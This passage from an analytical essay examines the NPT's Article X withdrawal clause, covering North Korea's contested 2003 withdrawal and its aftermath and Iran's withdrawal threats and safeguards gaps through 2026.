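- 29 November: the IAEA calls on North Korea to clarify the reports of enrichment, and North Korea rejects the request.
- 12 December: North Korea announces that it is restarting its reactor and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.
- 22–24 December: North Korea cuts the seals itself and disrupts the surveillance equipment.
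- 27 December: it orders the inspectors to leave, and they go on 31 December.
- 6 January 2003: the IAEA's Board condemns these steps and calls on North Korea to restore the seals and cameras.

Safeguards had therefore ended in practice ten days before North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

### The announcement of 10 January 2003

North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal and said it was no longer bound by its safeguards agreement (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). It accused the United States of singling it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, threatening a blockade and stopping oil supplies, and it called the IAEA a servant of the United States.

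In the same statement, North Korea denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons and said its nuclear activities "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes such as generating electricity. If the United States gave up what North Korea called its hostile policy, North Korea might prove to the Americans, through a separate arrangement, that it was making no weapons. This offer would have replaced IAEA inspectors with a bilateral deal, which North Korea had been seeking for months in the form of a non-aggression treaty.

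North Korea's ambassador to the UN, Pak Gil Yon, told reporters that the withdrawal would take effect the next day. The president of the Security Council received a notification letter that morning and circulated it to the other members, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003). *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) records that the foreign ministry also addressed its letter to the treaty's other parties.

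### Was one day's notice enough?

North Korea argued that it did not need to give a new notice because only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Its first notice would have taken effect on 12 June 1993, and it had suspended that notice on 11 June.

A literal reading of Article X also gives North Korea's position some support. The article requires notice "three months in advance", which sets a minimum but no maximum. North Korea's March 1993 notice came well over three months before a withdrawal in January 2003. On this reading, North Korea would not have needed even the extra day.

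But the argument assumes that a state can suspend a notice and later resume it where it stopped. Neither Article X nor Article 68 of the Vienna Convention mentions suspension, though Article 68 allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect. North Korea's best evidence is its June 1993 joint statement with the United States, which used the word "suspend". The United States, however, could not waive a notice period that North Korea owed to every other party and to the Security Council. North Korea also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with keeping its withdrawal one day from completion. KCNA later claimed that the country would have "returned to the treaty" if the reactors had arrived on time, which implies that it had left despite that promise.

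Accepting the argument would also let any member give notice in a quiet year, suspend it one day before it took effect, and from then on leave on a day's notice. The other members would no longer have three months to respond. An Arms Control Association article by George Bunn and John Rhinelander pointed out that the revived notice left the Security Council only one day to act.

North Korea's reasons for leaving had also changed since the old notice. In 1993 it had complained about Team Spirit and the special inspection. By 2003 the allies no longer held an exercise under that name, although KCNA insisted that others had replaced it, and the IAEA's immediate concern was the broken seals. Most of the events in the 2003 statement had happened in the previous twelve months, so North Korea was relying on the old notice for its timing and on new events for its justification. If it was leaving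 because of the "axis of evil" speech and the end of the oil deliveries, it had made a new decision, and three months' notice was due. To rely on the events of 1993 instead, it needed to explain why it had been able to stay for ten years. It could answer that American hostility had continued throughout, but a threat that has continued for a decade is harder to describe as an extraordinary event.

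Article X also requires notice to all other parties and to the Security Council, and the membership of both had changed since North Korea's first notice in 1993. Brazil had joined the treaty in 1998 and Cuba in 2002, and the Council had different elected members. North Korea therefore owed a new notice with a new statement of events.

In January 2003 North Korea sent a letter of withdrawal to the Security Council and the treaty's parties and set out its reasons at length, while denying that it had to do either. *The Legality, or Lack Thereof, of North Korean Nuclear Weapons*, a law review article, doubts that the withdrawal was proper, arguing in part that North Korea cited no extraordinary event that endangered its interests. That objection is weak, because the government named several events and Article X leaves the judgement to the withdrawing state. The article's other objection, that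 the days of notice were a decade apart, is much stronger.

The only real defect in the second notice was therefore that the notice period was too short, which Asada corrects by counting three months from the announcement. Le Mon (2006), in *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing*, likewise concluded that the withdrawal probably took effect only after three months, and that the short notice did not make it void. Kirgis had written two weeks after the announcement that even this solution was "not certain". On 10 January, the day of the announcement, ElBaradei of the IAEA had also noted that under Article X a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, and an agency spokesman added that the safeguards agreement remained in place during that time. Du Preez and Potter described 10 April 2003 as the generally accepted date of withdrawal.

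### What other governments did with the three months

If the exit took effect on 10 April, other governments had the full notice period to respond. Initially, France condemned the decision, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged North Korea to reconsider. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told reporters that the matter would "ultimately have to go to the Security Council" (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*).

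On 12 February 2003, a month after North Korea gave notice, the IAEA's Board voted 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to report it to the Security Council for "further non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. A week later the Council passed the report to a group of experts. One diplomat told Reuters that members were studying the case because they had never seen one like it before.

The United States and others wanted the Council at least to issue a critical statement, but China and Russia blocked it. China argued on 8 April that a statement would complicate diplomacy. Russia had said since February that it was too early for the Council to get involved and that the United States and North Korea should talk directly. The Council met in private on 9 April, the last day before the withdrawal took effect. Afterwards its president told the press that members had "expressed their concern"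 and would follow developments.

The threat of a veto explains only part of this failure. Du Preez and Potter point out that the United States put the subject on the Council's agenda but did not press for action. The Council was deeply divided over the invasion of Iraq, which had begun three weeks earlier. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and had reportedly cooperated with North Korea on missiles and enrichment, held an elected seat. North Korea had also warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and its artillery was within range of Seoul.

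The depositaries issued a joint statement after the 1993 notice but not after the 2003 one. Du Preez and Potter found that neither the depositaries nor any other party had formally declared when, or whether, the 2003 withdrawal took effect. Russia and the United States, two of the three depositaries, disagreed about how to handle North Korea, which presumably made a joint statement harder to agree on.

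### A status nobody has decided

No NPT body has since ruled on whether North Korea is a member. At the 2005 review conference, the first since the announcement, the chair held North Korea's nameplate aside, which let the conference begin without deciding whether the country was still a member. UN documents continued to list it among the parties, with a note that its status was uncertain.

Governments contradicted themselves on whether North Korea was still a party. Le Mon found that the US State Department still listed it as one in its register of treaties in force on 1 January 2006, although an American official had told the 2005 conference that a withdrawal is complete after three months' notice. In Resolution 1695 of July 2006, the Security Council referred to North Korea's obligations under the NPT but also urged it to "return" to the treaty. The UN's disarmament department left North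 Korea out of an online list that Le Mon consulted.

The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this vagueness:

- If North Korea comes back, the treaty will never have had an official withdrawal, and there will be no precedent.
- Accepting the exit would leave members with two bad choices. They could do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Or they could impose penalties, for which the legal basis was unclear if the state had only exercised a right.
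- Accepting the exit would also create a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised not to build weapons, left, and built them.

The vagueness also has a drawback, because it let North Korea trade its membership for concessions. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT in exchange for security assurances and other benefits. Le Mon doubted that this commitment was legally binding, because North Korea had made it as one side of a bargain. The bargain soon stalled over the promised reactor and American action against a bank in Macao that held North Korean money.

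### The 2006 test and Resolution 1718

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The explosion was small, probably under one kiloton, but it ended any doubt that the country had a weapons programme. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. China and Russia voted for it, although in 2003 they had refused to support a non-binding statement criticising North Korea's conduct.

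The resolution required North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and its nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. It prohibited all UN members from supplying the country with certain arms and anything that could significantly help those programmes, ordered them to freeze the assets of people and organisations involved, and authorised them to inspect cargo. The Council also demanded that North Korea "retract" its announcement of withdrawal and "return" to the treaty. Since "retract" suggests that North Korea had not yet left and "return" suggests that it had, the Council again avoided taking a position on whether it was still a party.

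Resolution 1718 made the validity of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT less important legally, because the resolution binds North Korea as a member of the United Nations whether or not the withdrawal was valid. But the Security Council acted three and a half years after the exit, when it was trying to reverse a weapons programme rather than prevent one.

North Korea has carried out five more tests since then. A 2026 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported by DW, suggests that it may now have about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Such figures are uncertain. SIPRI bases its estimates mainly on what observers can see of a country's forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the country is thought to have produced (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

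In a statement of 6 May 2026, during that year's NPT review conference, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, declared that his country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Blackburn 2026, *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*). He called any attempt to make North Korea carry out treaty obligations a "wanton violation" of international law (Bernama 2026, *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances*). According to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Asserts 'Legitimate Nuclear Possession' on Global Stage*, the country dated its withdrawal to 1993. That would fit its old argument that its 2003 announcement only completed the notice it gave in 1993.

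In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference reaffirmed that North Korea cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. This is correct whether or not North Korea is a member, because the treaty limits that status to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, rejected the resolution two days later, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force* (2026). On 29 September the foreign ministry called North Korea a "responsible nuclear-weapon state" in a memorandum. The memorandum also accused the United States of abandoning its disarmament obligations and leaving arms-control treaties, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea blames US for 'worse crisis' in nuclear order* (2026).

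China's position has attracted attention because its veto protects North Korea from further sanctions. When Kim Jong-un met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, around early December 2026, neither side publicly mentioned denuclearization. When the Chinese embassy in Seoul was asked whether China now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, it pointed to its ambassador's remarks on 26 November that the NPT's "authority, continuity and integrity" must be upheld (Kim 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*).

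### Validity, breach and outcome

People who discuss North Korea's withdrawal often fail to separate whether it was valid, whether North Korea had already broken the treaty, and whether either made any difference.

North Korea's withdrawal was probably valid from 10 April 2003. The best remaining argument against its validity is that North Korea acted in bad faith. In talks in Beijing on 23–25 April, North Korean officials told the American delegation that they had nuclear weapons and had finished reprocessing the spent fuel from Yongbyon. In January the government had denied any intention of making such weapons. If the officials in Beijing were telling the truth, that denial was almost certainly false. But Article X does not require a withdrawing state to promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the NPT has no procedure for cancelling a withdrawal made in bad faith.

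North Korea also clearly violated its safeguards agreement before it left the treaty, by refusing the special inspection, cutting the seals and expelling the inspectors. It was less clear at the time whether it had also broken its promise in Article II not to make nuclear weapons. American intelligence believed that it had one or two weapons made from plutonium produced before 1994. South Korea's prime minister told parliament in February 2003 that nobody had confirmed this, and a Russian deputy foreign minister denied that North Korea had a weapons programme at all. The admission in Beijing is strong evidence of a breach, because North Korea could not have developed and built a bomb in the thirteen days since it left. Its officials could have been bluffing to improve their bargaining position, but the nuclear test in 2006 makes that less likely.

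The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, dismissed the withdrawal as secondary news, saying North Korea had already acknowledged violating the treaty. The enrichment programme alone would not have broken the NPT, but a secret plant built to supply material for nuclear weapons would violate both the duty to accept safeguards and the promise not to manufacture such weapons. North Korea denied making the admission, but by 2010 it was openly saying that it was developing an enrichment programme.

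Ruling that the withdrawal was invalid, or that North Korea had breached the treaty, would probably not have changed what happened. If the withdrawal was invalid, every later nuclear test violated Article II, but the Security Council imposed its sanctions without deciding that question. The Council could also have found a threat to the peace even if North Korea had kept all its obligations until the day it left. The breach was well documented by February 2003, but the Council still could not agree on a statement.

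*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the system nevertheless worked, because the NPT and the IAEA were designed to expose violations and leave enforcement to others. This fairly describes 1993 and 1994, when inspectors found the discrepancies, the notice period gave diplomats time, and the United States offered North Korea enough to stop its plutonium production for eight years. The argument is less persuasive for 2003, when other governments knew about the violations and had another three months to respond, but could not agree on a threat or an offer. On 27 February, six weeks before the notice expired, American officials confirmed that the Yongbyon reactor was running again.

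## Iran's threats to withdraw

Iran has never given notice under Article X, but its officials have raised the possibility in one crisis after another. The clause suits such threats because each state judges for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal are met, so other governments cannot dismiss the threats as legally empty. A state may also revoke its notice before it takes effect, so Iran could give the required three months' notice and still change its mind. Iran aims the threat at governments that want inspectors in the country, chiefly the United States and its European allies. The threat is also dangerous for Iran, because the more seriously Israel and the United States take it, the more reason they may see to attack before Iran withdraws.

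### From the nuclear deal to the June 2025 strikes

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom to accept tight limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran initially kept to its commitments but eventually resumed prohibited activities (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

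Within a year of the American exit from the nuclear deal, Iran's leaders were apparently discussing leaving the NPT. In a recent book, the former ambassador Hossein Mousavian describes what Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, told him in New York on 29 April 2019 about conversations with the president and the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, translates part of the passage. The proposal was for Iran to suspend its NPT commitments while opening direct negotiations with Trump, who had rejected the enrichment that Iran regarded as its right under the treaty. An Iranian news site claimed in its headline about the book that Khamenei had agreed to leave the NPT but refused to negotiate.

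AGSI suggests that the leadership's inclination to leave the treaty may be "systemic rather than merely tactical". But the evidence is a second-hand account published seven years later, and the proposal was to use suspension as an opening move in a negotiation. Iran stayed in the treaty, though in January 2020 Zarif publicly threatened that it would withdraw if the European parties to the nuclear deal took its case to the UN Security Council.

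The Europeans could threaten to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted, a power that was due to expire in October 2025. In a 2024 debate described in the Stimson Center's *Iranians Debate Whether It's Time to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, the Tehran-based analyst Rahman Ghahremanpour gave this threat as a reason for Iran not to leave the NPT.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. On 16 June Iran's foreign ministry said that members of parliament were preparing a bill that could take the country out of the NPT, and that the government has to enforce what parliament passes, according to Reuters' *Iran mulls NPT exit as lawmakers draft new bill, says foreign ministry* (2025). The ministry may have meant to deter the United States from joining in, but American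 forces struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, two days before the fighting ended.

### Suspended inspections and restored sanctions

Iran responded with a measure short of withdrawal. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the security of the country's nuclear facilities was guaranteed. The next day The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reported that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said Iran would stay in the treaty.

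Iranian officials maintained that the law did not break Iran's obligations because it suspended the safeguards agreement without terminating it (Kwong, *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*, 2025). The IAEA answered that Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). North Korea had claimed a similar "virtual suspension" in 1993. The IAEA has the stronger argument, because only a valid exit from the NPT ends such an agreement.

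On 9 September Araghchi and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It came too late to satisfy France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had started the "snapback" procedure on 28 August. Snapback restores the old UN sanctions thirty days after a request unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto cannot block their return. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 28 September. The three governments cited Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. Pezeshkian called the move "unfair, unjust, and illegal".

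Members of Iran's parliament submitted about fifteen draft plans for leaving the NPT, according to Eghtesad Online's *Commission Finalizes Draft on Iran's NPT Withdrawal, Parliament Yet to Decide* (2025). One member, Mohammad-Mannan Raeisi, argued that staying in the treaty while being sanctioned for supposedly seeking a bomb was "the worst of both worlds" (Iran International's *Lawmaker urges nuclear weapons for Iran in 'lawless jungle' world*). But President Pezeshkian had already told reporters on 26 September, two days before the sanctions took effect, that Iran would not leave in response to them. This gave up whatever leverage the threat had. In October the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, confirmed that leaving was "not on the agenda", according to Iran International's *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

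Ghahremanpour had given the danger of snapback, the return of sanctions, as a reason for Iran to stay in the treaty. Once the Europeans had used snapback, they could not threaten it again. Iran stayed anyway, so it must have had other reasons.

On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's Board called on Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" and to account for its enriched uranium. Nineteen members voted in favour, China, Niger and Russia voted against, and twelve abstained. The British ambassador, speaking for the United States and the three European governments, argued that the resolution required only what Iran was already obliged to do (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

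### War and withdrawal bills in 2026

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the war began. The main steps since then are:

- **28 February:** The United States and Israel attack military sites and Iran's political and military leadership. Khamenei is among the dead.
- **28 March:** Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, introduces a bill to leave the NPT.
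- **18 June:** The United States and Iran sign a memorandum of understanding on ending the war, which gives them sixty days to negotiate a final agreement.
- **17 August:** The sixty days run out, and the fate of the talks is unclear.
- **19 September:** Al Jazeera publishes an interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, says Iran has not decided whether to withdraw and that the decision depends on Washington's behaviour.
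- **20 September:** Another member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submits an urgent bill for withdrawal.
- **23 November:** Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security and foreign policy commission, says that members have registered several withdrawal bills and that parliament is waiting for the country's leadership to agree.

Iran had still not given formal notice by 5 December 2026, so the three months have not begun.

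Shariati's bill would also repeal the law that implements the 2015 deal and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreements look like an attempt to replace the civilian nuclear cooperation Iran would lose by leaving the NPT.

Iran meanwhile continued to participate in the treaty. It submitted five working papers to the NPT review conference that opened on 27 April. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, promised at the conference to work towards a final document, but the conference failed to adopt one.

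In an interview, Mohsen Rezaei openly used the threat of withdrawal to bargain. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) lists his conditions for ending the war: a halt to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the American naval blockade. None of these conditions concerns the NPT, and most parties to the treaty could do nothing to meet them. Rezaei later said Iran might leave the treaty if the war resumed, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

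### Who would decide

Any member of Iran's parliament can attract attention by drafting a withdrawal bill, but several bodies must act before the draft leads to a notice under Article X. A bill goes first to parliament's Presiding Board. Haji Deligani and Shariati both asked for "triple urgency", a fast-track procedure. If parliament passes a bill, the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, can veto it. The government would still have to send the notice to start the three-month withdrawal period.

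Iran's constitution gives the Supreme Leader the final word on strategic matters, so Iran could not withdraw from the treaty without his approval, as dpa's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025) explains. Khamenei's death did not change that rule. The Supreme National Security Council, where senior military and civilian officials coordinate security policy, also plays a large part in the decision.

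Azizi's statement on 23 November fits this order. He promised that parliament would act urgently once the authorities agreed, which means it will wait for them. In September, his fellow commission member Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani said more bluntly that, because of "directives" from higher officials, Iran would not leave the treaty, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026).

The number of bills is therefore poor evidence of how close Iran is to leaving. Parliament had about fifteen drafts in September 2025 and voted on none of them. When Shariati introduced his bill the following March, the war had stopped parliament from meeting in person, and nobody knew when it would sit again. On 29 September 2026 the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, promised only that parliament would consider a proposal and study its international implications (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)).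 By contrast, when the leadership wanted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, the president signed the law eight days after the fighting ended.

### What the inspectors no longer know

The IAEA tries to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where a state's declared nuclear material is. Once the record breaks, inspectors can later measure whatever material the state shows them, but they may never be able to establish what happened during the gap.

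The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day of the first strikes in June 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency has no later measurement of the stockpile and cannot determine how much enriched uranium Iran now has, how far Iran has enriched it or where it is.

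Iran let inspectors return to facilities that the June 2025 strikes had not damaged, but the attacks of February 2026 halted their work again. In early June 2026 they visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had no access to any other declared facility. In September Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites more than a year earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

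Some of the gaps are older than the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and stopped giving the IAEA early notice of the design of new nuclear facilities. The agency also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it cannot estimate how many Iran has. A small centrifuge plant would be much easier to hide than the large halls at Natanz.

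One such plant may be at Isfahan, where Iran declared a new enrichment facility shortly before the June 2025 war. The IAEA had planned its first visit for 13 June, the day the Israeli strikes began. It still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

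Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and the continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It also accuses the agency of being ready to pass secrets to the countries that bombed Iran. Russia and China have defended Iran by pointing to the danger for inspectors in a war zone. Grossi replied that his staff had worked in Ukraine throughout the war there.

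The danger on site would not explain why Iran has withheld documents. The IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, and Iran also owes it a written report on the bombed facilities and their material. An Iranian official could answer that accurately reporting where the uranium is would help anyone who wanted to bomb it, which is an understandable worry after two rounds of strikes. But if that worry justified withholding the information, safeguards would stop working whenever a member had a powerful enemy.

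The missing record also makes the three-month notice period less useful, because without a baseline inspectors could not check whether anything had disappeared, and other governments would have to guess. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, warns that knowledge of the material "might be lost forever" and sees no prospect of full safeguards until Iran and the United States settle the war and the future of the nuclear programme.

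Withdrawal from the NPT would still end Iran's safeguards agreement. Grossi relied on that agreement when he told the Security Council in October 2026 that access for inspectors was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. The restored Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend enrichment, would continue to apply because they rest on the UN Charter, although Iran denies that their restoration was lawful.

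### Iran's legal case

Article X's wording favours a member whose inspected facilities have been attacked. Kwong, of the Carnegie Endowment, considers Iran's case for invoking the article "fairly straightforward" and expects many governments that opposed the strikes to sympathise, or at least not to object.

In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, the Iranian diplomat Najafi (2026) told the review conference that the United States had tried to force Iran to give up its right to a full nuclear fuel cycle and, when Iran refused, had joined with a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty to attack its safeguarded facilities. He called such policies a material breach of the NPT and said they were particularly objectionable coming from a depositary.

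The breach argument is harder to sustain than the argument from Article X. No article of the NPT expressly prohibits attacks on nuclear plants, and Israel cannot breach a treaty it never joined. The relevant rules come from outside the NPT. Mukhatzhanova considers the attacks a violation of international law because the Security Council had not authorised them. The IAEA's General Conference has declared that an armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, though the American and Israeli governments would dispute that Iran's facilities fit this description. Iran doesn't have to prove that the attacks were illegal in order to withdraw, because Article X requires extraordinary events, not a breach by another state.

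The war of June 2025 supports a withdrawal more clearly than the war of 2026. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged enrichment plants under IAEA safeguards, so their connection to the treaty is obvious. In 2026 the attackers aimed mainly at other targets and hit few nuclear sites, among them Natanz and the area around the Bushehr plant, where a structure about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged. But Trump justified the 2026 attack partly by saying that Iran's leaders had "rejected every opportunity to renounce their nuclear ambitions". That makes it difficult to argue, especially for the United States, that the second war was an ordinary armed conflict, however grave, with little relation to the NPT's subject matter.

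Iran's own record is the main objection. In its finding of 12 June 2025, the Board cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. From an American or European point of view, Iran created the crisis by breaking its obligations and now wants to use the consequences as an excuse to escape those obligations. When the UN sanctions returned, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described them as a message that Iran would be "held to account", and added that diplomacy remained possible if Iran accepted direct talks.

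Najafi replied that nobody had reported the diversion of "even one gram" of Iran's enriched uranium. This is accurate, but it does not answer the Board's finding that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The dispute before the war was largely about material and places that Iran had failed to declare, so even a perfect account of the declared stock would not settle it.

Iran's better answer is that its safeguards agreement already provides a remedy for non-compliance, which is referral to the Security Council. Nothing in the agreement allows another government to bomb the facilities, and Israel attacked one day after the Board's finding. Mukhatzhanova thinks no one can know whether Iran would have improved its cooperation, but she accepts that the timing leaves room to argue that Iran never had much of a chance to do so.

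Iran's non-compliance does not remove its right to withdraw, because Article X does not limit withdrawal to members that have complied with the treaty. But it weakens Iran's claim to be acting in good faith, and Iran's conduct since the strikes may weaken that claim more. If Iran withdrew after withholding information about its uranium for well over a year, it would find it hard to persuade others that it had not used the time to prepare a weapon.

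The reasons Iranian politicians give for withdrawing are another problem. In August 2026 Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for the parliamentary commission, recommended withdrawal as the "best response" to American economic pressure. A notice based on that pressure would be much weaker than one based on the bombing. Mohsen Rezaei's position is also hard to reconcile with Article X. If Iran can stay in the treaty provided that the United States releases Iranian money and lifts the blockade, its supreme interests do not seem to require it to leave. Iran could reply that American hostility is the danger and that these steps would show the hostility had ended. North Korea used similar reasoning in 1993, when it suspended its withdrawal in return for American assurances.

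### Why Iran has not left

Iranians who favor withdrawing from the treaty argue that their country has kept its side of the bargain and received nothing in return. In March 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, asked what benefit there was in a treaty whose "bullying parties" denied Iran its rights and attacked its facilities (FDD's *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026)). Mohsen Rezaei said in August that the war had shown that an atomic bomb was more effective than hundreds of F-35 fighter jets. In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster).

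Officially, Iran still rejects nuclear weapons. Mohsen Rezaei told Al Jazeera that Iran remained committed to Khamenei's religious decree against them, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future". Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take withdrawal from the NPT as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb, or at least the option of building one (*Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?*, 2026). He expects more political and economic pressure to follow, and possibly more military action.

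The three-month notice period makes this risk worse because it would give Israel and the United States time to decide whether to strike. Kwong sees the same period as a last chance for diplomacy, in which European governments might persuade Iran to ship out some of its highly enriched uranium and obtain assurances against further attacks. But Iran was bombed in February 2026 while it was negotiating, so its leaders have little reason to assume that talks would protect them.

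Staying in the treaty also gives Iran much of what it would gain by leaving. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, told DW that membership combined with restricted inspections keeps other governments uncertain about Iran's capabilities and intentions. Withdrawal, he said, would turn "a dispute over compliance into an explicit declaration of intent". This is a persuasive account of Iran's behaviour since July 2025, although ambiguity did not protect the country from a second war, which began while inspections were restricted.

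Bakhshayesh Ardestani reaches the same practical conclusion, although he has openly supported building a bomb. In September 2025 he argued that Iran should have built one "without leaving the NPT", as China had, according to Iran International. The comparison is mistaken, because China joined the treaty in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, whereas Iran joined by promising not to make a bomb. A year later, when Haji Deligani submitted his bill, Bakhshayesh Ardestani argued that Iran should withdraw only if it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could do the country further harm.

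His reasoning is coherent, because a state that withdraws before building a weapon warns its enemies while it still can't deter them, whereas one that builds first can withdraw once it has a deterrent. But building first would violate the NPT, and withdrawing under Article X afterwards could not make it lawful. His remarks are evidence of how one hawkish politician sees the choice, but they don't establish that the leadership has adopted his plan.

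Russia and China give Iran another reason to be careful. Neither supports withdrawal, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026). Both have defended Iran at the IAEA and voted to keep the UN sanctions lifted, but the NPT also protects their own privileged status as nuclear-weapon states. Russia is involved in Iran's civilian nuclear sector, notably at Bushehr, and Bayat warns that withdrawal could make such cooperation much harder, legally and politically. Iran's neighbours might also react. Kwong notes that Saudi Arabia has said it will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

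The threat has visibly achieved little. It did not prevent the American strikes in June 2025 or the return of sanctions that September. The memorandum of June 2026 followed a war in which Iran had also tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route for oil. That probably worried Washington more than a bill in a parliament that could not meet. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Four days later Azizi announced that parliament's withdrawal bills were ready.

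## Why the clause is called a loophole, and the case for keeping it

Ghana's delegate complained of a loophole before the NPT was finished, and critics of Article X still make the charge. It does not depend on anyone breaking a rule. A patient government could keep every promise in the treaty and still end up close to a bomb:

1. It joins the NPT and concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
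2. It builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which the treaty permits, and trains people to run it.
3. It accumulates enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors count the material and find none missing.
4. It gives notice of withdrawal, citing extraordinary events of which it is the only judge.
5. Three months later its safeguards agreement ends. The inspectors leave, and the government keeps the plants, the material and the staff.
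6. Article II no longer binds it, so it can build a weapon without violating the NPT.

A state that leaves the treaty to make weapons with its civilian nuclear plants might face two legal obstacles. Equipment from a foreign supplier may come under older IAEA safeguards that continue after the state withdraws. A lawyer could also argue that a government which wanted a bomb all along never used its plants for the "peaceful purposes" that Article IV protects. But somebody would have to prove the government's intention, and an enrichment plant looks much the same whether it is meant for fuel or for weapons.

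This lawful route differs from North Korea's, in which a member cheats first and leaves when inspectors catch it. A member that leaves lawfully has committed no violation for the IAEA's Board to report to the Security Council. Ford thinks nobody should defend a country that tries to "cure" a violation by withdrawing, but he sees a principled case against restricting withdrawal as such.

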